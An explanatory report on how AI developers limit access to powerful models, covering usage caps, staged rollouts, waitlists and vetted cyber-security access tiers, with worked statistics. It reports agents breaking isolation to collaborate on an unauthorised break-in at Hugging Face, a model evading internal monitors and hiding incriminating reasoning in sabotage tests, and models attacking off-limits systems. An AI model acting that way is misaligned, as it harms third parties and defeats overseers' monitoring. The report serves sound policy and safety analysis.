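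Rivals give similar reasons. OpenAI dropped its five-hour limits on Work and Codex when it released GPT-5.6, then brought them back in August for Plus subscribers. The head of Codex said this would help OpenAI manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). Google says in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that it relies on its tiers to manage load and share access fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic also cite misuse as a reason for their API limits, but OpenAI's example is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it, and the victims would be OpenAI and its customers.

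The details of the limits also suggest that they are meant to save computing power rather than to limit danger. Anthropic leaves most stored input out of its count, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from storage. This fits the aim of saving computing power, since Anthropic charges only a fraction of the usual price for stored input. It makes less sense as a limit on attackers, because an agent working through a network constantly rereads the same material. On subscription plans, Anthropic also applies the same rules to its restricted Mythos models as to Fable, which should cost about the same to run. If Anthropic set caps according to danger, one might expect a lower cap on Mythos, although the company could answer that vetting already deals with the extra risk.

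A cap that exists to save chips still helps with safety, because it slows a spammer down and gives the developer time to notice. Suppose a spammer who wants to send 10 million requests a month is caught after three days. Without a cap, they would have sent a million requests by then. A cap of 50,000 a month would limit them to 50,000, all of which they could send on the first day. Spreading the same allowance evenly over the month would limit them to 5,000. Daily and hourly limits therefore give the developer more time to respond than monthly ones.

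This reply assumes that detection takes a fixed time. If the monitoring system reacts only after 5,000 suspicious requests, the spammer can send 5,000 either way, in about 22 minutes without a cap or in three days with a daily cap. The cap then helps only if a person has to review the case before the account is closed. During a one-day review, an uncapped spammer could send another 333,000 requests and a capped one fewer than 1,700.

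When a company changes its usage caps for capacity reasons, it has a good opportunity to measure how the caps affect misuse. When Anthropic doubled its limits in May, spam and other volume harms should have risen if the old limits had been holding them back, while harms that take only a single answer should have stayed level. OpenAI's change in August would make an even better test, because subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan remained free of five-hour limits and could serve as a comparison group. It would also be useful to know how many banned accounts had reached a cap before the ban. If hardly any had, the caps were not slowing the people the company caught. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Android Authority's report included figures on misuse.

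OpenAI published one relevant result from the GPT-3 period, though without figures. It had limited the length of each output because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. A pilot study that allowed longer texts showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI later thought that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Such posts fit within a length limit, but a cap on the number of requests might restrict them.

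## Waitlists and staged rollouts

Waitlists and staged rollouts limit how soon people get a model, while usage caps limit what they can do with it once they have it. Only a staged rollout is also an experiment, because the developer uses what happens with each group to decide whether to admit the next. If the first thousand users found a serious fault, the developer would hold back the next thousand, but with a waitlist it would still admit them on the planned date.

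### What makes a stage more than a delay

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies up customers' files and occasionally deletes the wrong ones. The company starts with 1,000 customers. For this to count as a stage in a rollout, the company needs to measure something, such as the number of wrongful deletions per 10,000 sessions. It needs to set a criterion beforehand, for example that it will admit more customers only if that number is below two. It also needs to be able to reverse the release, by switching the agent off or restoring an earlier version.

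Fixing the criterion beforehand matters because a company that is eager to launch can usually find a period without problems to justify expanding access. If a fault occurs once a month on average, there is a 79% chance that it won't occur in a given week. A company that checks every Friday and expands after the first clean week has a 99% chance of expanding within three weeks, having learned very little about the fault.

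A developer can reverse a rollout only if it still hosts the model. Even then, customers who have built products on the model will object, and withdrawal does not undo the harm already done.

A waitlist can also support an experiment if the developer admits people at random, because those still waiting form a comparison group. If 2,000 companies apply for a security tool and the developer picks 1,000 by lot, it can later check whether those companies suffered fewer break-ins than the 1,000 still waiting. Admitting people first come, first served makes the comparison less reliable, because it selects the keenest applicants, who may use the system more skilfully or more recklessly than everyone else.

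### What a pilot can find

If a fault has probability p of occurring in one session, the chance of avoiding it in that session is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding it in n independent sessions is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which gives:

**chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions on average, there is a 9.5% chance that it will occur at least once in a pilot of 1,000 users with ten sessions each. The developer would need about 300,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95%.

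| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 sessions | In 100,000 sessions | In 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Small pilots are useful for finding common faults, which can do a great deal of damage in total. But they miss rare disasters, so a pilot that turns up no problems is weak evidence about rare failures.

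A pilot without faults is weak evidence that a wider release will be safe. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n sessions pass without a particular fault, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean sessions, that limit is roughly 1 in 3,300. If the public then runs 10 million sessions a month, the fault could still occur about 3,000 times a month.

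A developer can use the same rule to decide how fast to expand. If it runs ten times as many sessions after a clean stage of n sessions, it should be prepared for up to about 30 accidents in the next stage (3/n multiplied by 10n). If it only doubles the number, it should be prepared for up to about six. These figures do not depend on how large the stages are, so a company that could tolerate six wrongful deletions but not 30 should double rather than multiply by ten. When even one accident would be too many, no rate of expansion is slow enough, because repeating a clean stage at the same size could still bring up to about three.

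Seeing the fault once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. If a pilot of 300,000 sessions has one accident, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. Narrowing the estimate to within about 20% takes around 100 accidents, and that many would be a serious problem in themselves.

These figures are optimistic, because real pilots break the formula's assumptions. Ten sessions by one user are not fully independent. If a fault affects only people with an unusual computer setup, the chance of finding it depends on the number of users, and 1,000 users may include nobody with that setup. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a pilot made up of trusted partners is a poor test of deliberate misuse. Finally, the developer has to notice the fault when it happens, and a developer that notices only one case in ten needs 3 million sessions instead of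 300,000.

Developers can find faults in fewer sessions by giving early access to trusted testers, whose job is to look for faults and report them. If these testers provoke a fault 100 times as often as ordinary users do, 3,000 of their sessions are about as likely to reveal it as 300,000 ordinary ones. This works for faults that someone has thought to look for.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, was the first well-known staged release of a language model. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

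*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the measurements that OpenAI and several universities took during this time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the models' texts were. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

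The release included measurements, and at least one of them influenced a decision, but it had no numerical criterion. In May OpenAI listed factors it had weighed, including evidence of actual use and how soon others might build a similar model, but it set no threshold for any of them. OpenAI also could not reverse a stage, because each one put another set of weights on the internet permanently, so it could only withhold the next larger model.

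Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model had limited value by the end. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan partly to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

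Critics thought the caution was excessive, and OpenAI came to agree. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's later view that it had treated GPT-2 with caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of such systems. Mowshowitz warns against concluding that OpenAI merely looked silly, without working out why the decision was a mistake. Nine months without serious misuse is good evidence about a weak model, but it doesn't show much about whether to stage the release of a stronger one.

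OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and admitted developers from a waitlist between June 2020 and November 2021. It said that progress on safeguards had allowed it to end the waitlist. It had prepared mainly for propaganda, so most of what it learned about misuse came from watching people use the model. Its trial of longer outputs was more like a staged rollout than the waitlist was, because OpenAI changed one rule for some users, compared the number of violations and could have reversed the change.

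OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, in April 2022. In its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that May, it said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. It also reported that its systems had flagged 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations of its rules. That is roughly one image in 6,700, so a sample of 20,000 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one confirmed violation. A pilot of this size was well suited to finding violations that OpenAI's filters could recognise.

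In July OpenAI said it would invite a million people over the following weeks, which would have taken 19 years at 1,000 a week. On 22 August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator that anyone could run without a waitlist. OpenAI dropped its own waitlist on 28 September, saying that better filters and new ways of detecting misuse had made this possible.

The timing suggests that competition also played a part, but OpenAI had begun to expand access quickly a month before Stable Diffusion's release, so it may have been about to end the waitlist anyway. Either way, the release made the waitlist less effective, because people still waiting in September could make similar images with Stable Diffusion, under fewer restrictions.

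### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google both released their most capable models in stages, starting with organisations that defend computer systems. The next two sections cover how such organisations qualify and what they gain from early access.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It had never given a model this rating before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and that it declined to give a date for the broad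 release.

The release began two days later. At first, only a limited number of Daybreak customers could use Astra (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*). In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days".

OpenAI put Astra's most advanced hacking abilities on a slower schedule. The launch version would review code and patch flaws but refused to write an exploit to prove a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to loosen restrictions for a small group of testers first, then for more Daybreak members in the following weeks.

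OpenAI does not appear to have published a criterion for expanding access from the first Daybreak customers to everyone else. The Critical rating has a published definition, but it only determines how strong the safeguards must be before release. OpenAI also promised the next stage within days, before the first had produced any results, which suggests it expected no surprises. On that evidence, the first few days were closer to a short waitlist than to an experiment, although OpenAI could still have stopped the rollout if something had gone badly wrong.

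Most of the measurement came before the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size is good for comparing common kinds of misbehaviour, but it would have a 42% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

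OpenAI also ran tests designed to draw the models into attacking systems they had no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in about half of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a caution to its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

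OpenAI made the safeguards stricter at launch than it ultimately wanted and planned to loosen them as it learned. This order is sensible because relaxing a restriction is easier than undoing an attack. However, a developer hears more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too weak, because customers complain when their legitimate work is blocked and attackers don't report the safeguards they get past. A developer that adjusts its safeguards according to these reports will tend to loosen them, whether or not that is safe.

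Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but outside the company only members of its Fairwind Program for vetted defenders could use it, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). More than 650 organisations had joined the programme by then. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google said releasing such abilities safely required a phased approach, and that it was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers. Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" but gave no date, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026).

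Google widened access 13 days later. It lists Argon as generally available through its API from 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got it in the Gemini app and in search on the same day. Google had originally named only paying API customers and Ultra subscribers as next in line, so the second stage was larger than planned. Google also extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

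Like OpenAI, Google does not appear to have published a criterion for expanding access. It may have had one internally, and 13 days could have been long enough to learn something. If all 650 organisations had used Argon, each would have needed to run about 36 sessions a day to reach 300,000 in total, which is not many for a large security firm running automated agents.

But those sessions would not have tested the product Google was about to sell, because Fairwind members got Argon without its safeguards against hacking and paying customers got it with them. Google could learn from these defenders how well Argon finds flaws and whether it strays from its instructions. It could not learn how often an attacker would get past the safeguards, because the defenders' version lacked them and Google had chosen people who were unlikely to attack anyone. For that, Google had to rely on internal and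 external testers who tried to break the safeguards.

Google's pricing also encouraged people to start early. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report, gives the launch price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both doubling after 30 November. This is the opposite of using a high launch price to limit the number of early users. Google had commercial reasons to hurry, because it had not released a new flagship model since November 2025 and OpenAI and Anthropic had since moved ahead.

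### When slow adoption pays

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) makes the economic case for adopting a technology slowly while its harms are uncertain. In its model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people can be that the technology is safe. If a disaster does happen, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, so they continue to suffer damage. An industry that waits can still avoid the technology if a disaster happens, so it is best to start where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption as confidence grows.

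They also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. This applies when the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, because faster improvement then puts more at risk. Without regulation, companies adopt too soon because other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to all industries helps but generally does not produce the best result.

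In this model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few of them use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that learning can require use. If harms come to light only when people use AI in the real world, delaying adoption postpones both the harms and their discovery. That generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

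An invented example shows how much this matters. In each of two periods, full use means a million sessions, which bring $10 million in benefits. There is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it causes one accident per 100,000 sessions, and each accident costs $4 million. In the second period, everyone uses the technology unless they know it is dangerous. In that case, only half of the first-period users continue, because they cannot go back.

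With full use from the start, the first period has an 80% chance of gaining $10 million and a 20% chance of losing $30 million, so it is worth $2 million on average. The second is worth $5 million on average, because only half of the users are stuck if the technology is dangerous. The table gives the total for this and three slower starts. In the middle column, people find out after the first period whether the technology is dangerous, whatever they do. In the last column, they find out only if an accident happens.

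| Sessions in the first period | Expected value if time reveals the danger | Expected value if only an accident reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 10,000 | $8.0 million | $2.6 million |
| 300,000 | $7.7 million | $7.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |

When time reveals the danger, waiting is best, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue. But if everyone could go back, starting with full use would be worth $10 million and would beat waiting even in this case. When only an accident reveals the danger, waiting is the worst choice, as Gans's argument implies. A pilot of 10,000 sessions is hardly better, because it would probably miss the danger and everyone would then adopt the technology with false confidence. A large but partial release is the best of the four options, because it is 95% likely to expose the danger and leaves fewer people unable to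 go back than full use would.

Which column fits depends on the harm. OpenAI guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3 and found out by letting them use it. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, exposed no real company to Astra when it found that the model could break into a simulated company network. Tests like this one often reveal dangerous abilities to developers before anyone adopts the model. Without customers, it is harder to learn how often criminals will use those abilities and whether safeguards will stop them. The example also assumes that people can recover from an accident and learn from it. Gans's argument is much weaker for a harm so large that nobody would accept even one case of it in exchange for information.

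### Harm that starts inside the developer

All these arguments are about when customers should get a model, but a model can do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities internally. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened.

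No customer took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so no price, waitlist or other limit on customers could have prevented it. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its commercial products would have stopped the attack. If so, its customers were using better-protected models than its own testers. Tests of hacking ability often have this problem, because the testers need to see what a model can do with its safeguards off.

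OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's, and deactivated the unreleased model. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once it met new safety requirements. It also isolated its test systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. The test in effect makes employee use the first stage of a release, which OpenAI can stop if a model fails.

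Employees are often the largest group of early users. Thousands of people at Google were already using Argon when the company announced it, and internal teams, like the Fairwind defenders, had a version without the safeguards against hacking. If a model behaves dangerously on its own initiative, it may well do so first inside the company.

An internal stage can only reveal misbehaviour that the developer notices. OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in, which is longer than the few days it later planned between Astra's release to its first customers and its general release. Its monitoring has improved since July, but the models have also become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts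 of sabotage. If the monitors catch only half of incidents, OpenAI needs twice as many clean sessions to be equally confident that a model is safe to release.

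## Vetted access and tiers

Unlike a staged rollout, which ends when everyone has the product, vetted access can last indefinitely. Firms hired to attack their clients' networks and find weaknesses, for example, will always need help that a developer does not want to give the general public. Developers now commonly sell a public model with strict safeguards and offer approved users the same model, or a specialised one, with fewer refusals.

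### Trusted testers and vetted users

Trusted testers get access to look for faults, whereas vetted users get it for their own work. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several early versions of the filters it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which helped Anthropic strengthen its defences. Testers also measure what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated multi-step attacks.

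A developer should use different criteria to choose testers and vetted users. Testers should be skilled at breaking things and report what they find, even if they dislike the company. Vetted users should have a legitimate need and safeguard their access.

OpenAI gave some customers early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, and they used it to defend their systems. Such customers will report refusals that get in their way, but they have little reason to look for ways to abuse the model, so a developer still needs other testers to do that.

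### One model in two versions

The first clear example of this design was Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. The two have the same abilities but differ in what Anthropic lets users do with them. This let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone without first making its hacking abilities safe for everyone. Anthropic had withheld the earlier Claude Mythos Preview from the public entirely.

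A developer can make the less restricted version by switching off the filters outside the model, or by training a model to refuse less. OpenAI has done both. On the company's test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly everything even with the filters off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% of the requests. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

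A model that refuses less is not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks it did worse because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access levels change a model's response to a request. One user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit but refuses to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking the site and tests it by breaking into a local server.

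### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix them or to break into a system that runs the code. Filters that examine only the request will block some honest people or help some attackers, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well.

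In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or investigating a break-in, and individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for work that involves authorised attacks on systems. Only organisations can apply, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

The tiers also differ in which models they cover. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue's reduced refusals to Astra.

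An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The applicant needs two other ways of signing in, at least one of which must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy onto another device. The applicant then goes through the identity check. OpenAI also considers what the applicant wants to do and how much they could strengthen security more widely.

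The ban on resale also stops approved users from building Daybreak into products for their own customers. Otherwise, people OpenAI had never checked could use it through an approved user.

Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI at first gave the model to only a few customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). By default, the model accepts API requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved. However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer the model to all Red customers within weeks. If it does, the separate approval will have been more a stage in the rollout than a lasting third tier.

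### Anthropic's programme

Until October 2026, Anthropic gave security professionals access through two programmes. Project Glasswing offered Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program reduced refusals on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the Cyber Verification Program that covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet and has three tiers.

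| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the work they do, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, writing exploits | Organisations | A record of security work, stricter account security | Two weeks |
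| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. The requirements were much stricter in April, when only organisations Anthropic had selected could use Mythos Preview. Now a freelance researcher can apply for a newer Mythos model and may get an answer within two days, although the model would come with Defense Access safeguards.

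Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's internal red team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.

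Anthropic says that reviews for the Red Team tier are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government, has no target review time.

By default, approved customers must let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs another approval, and its staff must review the results before clients see them. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers send their own requests to the model.

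In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but attackers can hide their intent.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, on a set of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 for a user outside the programme, 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. Red Team users completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, only vetting, monitoring and the model's limited ability can prevent a Red Team user from carrying out a successful attack.

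### Google's programme and biology

Google launched its Fairwind Program in September 2026 for governments, healthcare providers and other organisations it considers high-priority defenders. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or sell it.

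Vetted access also exists outside computer security. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme offering less restricted versions to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Approval in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. Anthropic, for example, keeps the same biology safeguards in all three of its security tiers.

### Vetting as a test with errors

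Any vetting process will let in some malicious people and turn away some honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 1% of them are malicious, and the process judges 90% of each group correctly. It lets in 10 malicious people and turns away 990 honest ones, so about 92% of the people it turns away are honest.

Suppose also that a malicious person does one unit of harm with the ordinary model and 20 units with reduced refusals. The ten who get in do 200 units of harm, twice as much as all 100 would have done with the ordinary model. The 90 who fail the check can still use the ordinary model, which adds another 90 units.

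| Policy | Harm by malicious applicants | Honest applicants with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model for everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Reduced refusals after vetting | 290 | 8,910 |
| Reduced refusals for everyone | 2,000 | 9,900 |

Whether vetting makes deployment safer therefore depends on the alternative. It prevents 86% of the harm that would result from giving everyone the less restricted version. But compared with keeping strict safeguards for everyone, it nearly triples the harm from misuse:

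**added harm = malicious applicants × share who get in × (harm multiplier − 1)**

In the example this is 100 × 0.1 × 19, or 190 units. No check that makes errors can reduce it to zero, so a programme like this is justified only if honest users do enough good with their access. To break even, the 8,910 honest users would each need to prevent about 0.02 units of harm, which means 47 of them together would need to prevent as much harm as one malicious person does with the ordinary model. That seems achievable for people who fix flaws in widely used software, but less so for those who only want fewer interruptions.

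The formula also supports having several tiers. If a lower tier only doubles the harm a malicious user can do, a quick check that stops 80% of malicious applicants limits the added harm to 20 units. If an upper tier multiplies the harm by 20, the check has to stop 99% of them to keep the added harm to 19 units. A developer can therefore approve many people quickly for modest privileges and save its slow reviews for dangerous ones. Anthropic appears to do this, judging by its target times. Fields where one person could do extreme damage need a much stricter check. If reduced refusals in biology multiplied harm by 1,000, the check would have to stop about 99.8% of malicious applicants to keep the added harm at 190 units.

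Allowing people to reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days, also changes the result. If everyone who was refused applied once more and the two checks were independent, the number of honest people refused would fall from 990 to 99, while the number of malicious people admitted would rise from ten to 19. The checks are not independent, however, because a developer can keep a record of why it refused someone. A malicious applicant who returns under a new identity comes closer to getting an independent check, and would have a 52% chance of being admitted in seven such checks.

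### Monitoring and revocation

The example assumes that the ten malicious users keep their access for as long as they want it. If they cause harm at a steady rate that would reach 200 units in a year, banning them after a month limits the harm to about 17 units. But if they do all their damage on the first day, the ban prevents none of it. Revocation works well against long campaigns but not against someone who needs only a single exploit, though the records may still help investigators find that person.

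LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters. Monitoring has an advantage here because a reviewer can look at weeks of activity and ask the customer for proof that a test was authorised, while a filter must allow or block each request before the model answers.

Finding malicious users is difficult because almost everyone under review is honest. A monitoring system that flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones would flag nine malicious users and 89 honest ones among the 8,920 people admitted in the example. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because an authorised test can look exactly like an attack. If the rate were 10%, reviewers would have to find the nine malicious users among 900 flagged cases.

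Both companies can withdraw access. Anthropic may narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Individuals in Daybreak can also lose access without misusing it, for example by removing their only qualifying security key. They must then verify their identity again and reapply.

OpenAI has also withdrawn access from individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked the people affected to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had misused the access. The incident points to a weakness in the screening calculation, which treats each error as separate. A software fault can affect many applicants at once, and an attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly.

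### Does identity predict intent?

An identity check establishes who someone is, which gives the developer only some basis for inferring what they will do. People who have given their real names have more to lose if they are caught, and a ban is harder to evade when it applies to a passport instead of an email address. A long record of reporting flaws responsibly is also evidence of good character, since an attacker would need to do years of useful work to fake it.

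Other evidence is less useful for judging intent. A certificate in attacking networks proves skill, which a criminal may also have. Requiring a year of business registration and two certified testers would seriously hinder a casual criminal, but an intelligence service could meet the requirement at little expense by setting up a front company. As with price, the attackers who get past the check may be the most capable ones.

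Insiders are hard to screen out because they and their employers are who they claim to be. An employee at a respected testing firm may develop a grudge or a gambling debt after the firm gets approval. Anthropic asks organisations in its two upper tiers to confirm that they carry out background checks, but these cover only an employee's past. Seat limits reduce the number of possible insiders. Google requires members to track employee use, which gives some of the monitoring to the employer, who is more likely than Google to know which tests the employee was supposed to run.

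A developer can judge an account's owner correctly and still give access to someone else if the account is compromised. Physical security keys help prevent this because a thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password still cannot sign in without the key. They don't help if the thief controls a computer where the owner is already signed in.

Software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic will ban these keys from its Defense Access programme after 15 December 2026. Until then, customers can use them if they expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to complete a break-in in the AI Security Institute's tests. At that speed, three and a half days is enough for five break-ins in a row. OpenAI requires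 requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved networks, which also makes a stolen key much less useful.

Even when the right person is using the account and means well, the model may attack a system it shouldn't. OpenAI tested this by giving models a difficult hacking task and placing other systems nearby that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those systems in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. The test was designed to provoke such attacks, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But vetting the user does not reduce this risk, and reduced refusals may increase it by removing safeguards that would have stopped the model.

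### What the companies have published

Fairwind has at least 650 members. According to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners had access to an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many applicants they refuse, how often they revoke access for misuse, or how many approved users have caused harm. The error rates in the example are therefore invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with real ones.

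There is no public standard for how accurate vetting should be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers what a model can do but, as The Next Web pointed out in August, does not govern who gets access to it.

A developer could estimate how many malicious applicants its vetting lets in by hiring people to apply with false identities and invented firms. If ten out of 100 succeeded, the true rate for applicants of that kind would probably be between 5% and 18%. It could estimate how many honest people it turns away by investigating a random sample of refused applications much more thoroughly. Neither test would detect insiders who become malicious after approval, so the developer would also need to count confirmed misuse among its approved users.

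## Giving defenders access first

Developers can use vetting to decide who gets a capability first, as well as who gets it at all. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, the developer can give it to the people who protect those systems and withhold it from everyone else while they make repairs. The argument that this makes deployment safer has three premises:

1. The chosen defenders have the capability before attackers do.
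2. They find the flaws that matter.
3. The repairs reach the systems people use before the head start ends.

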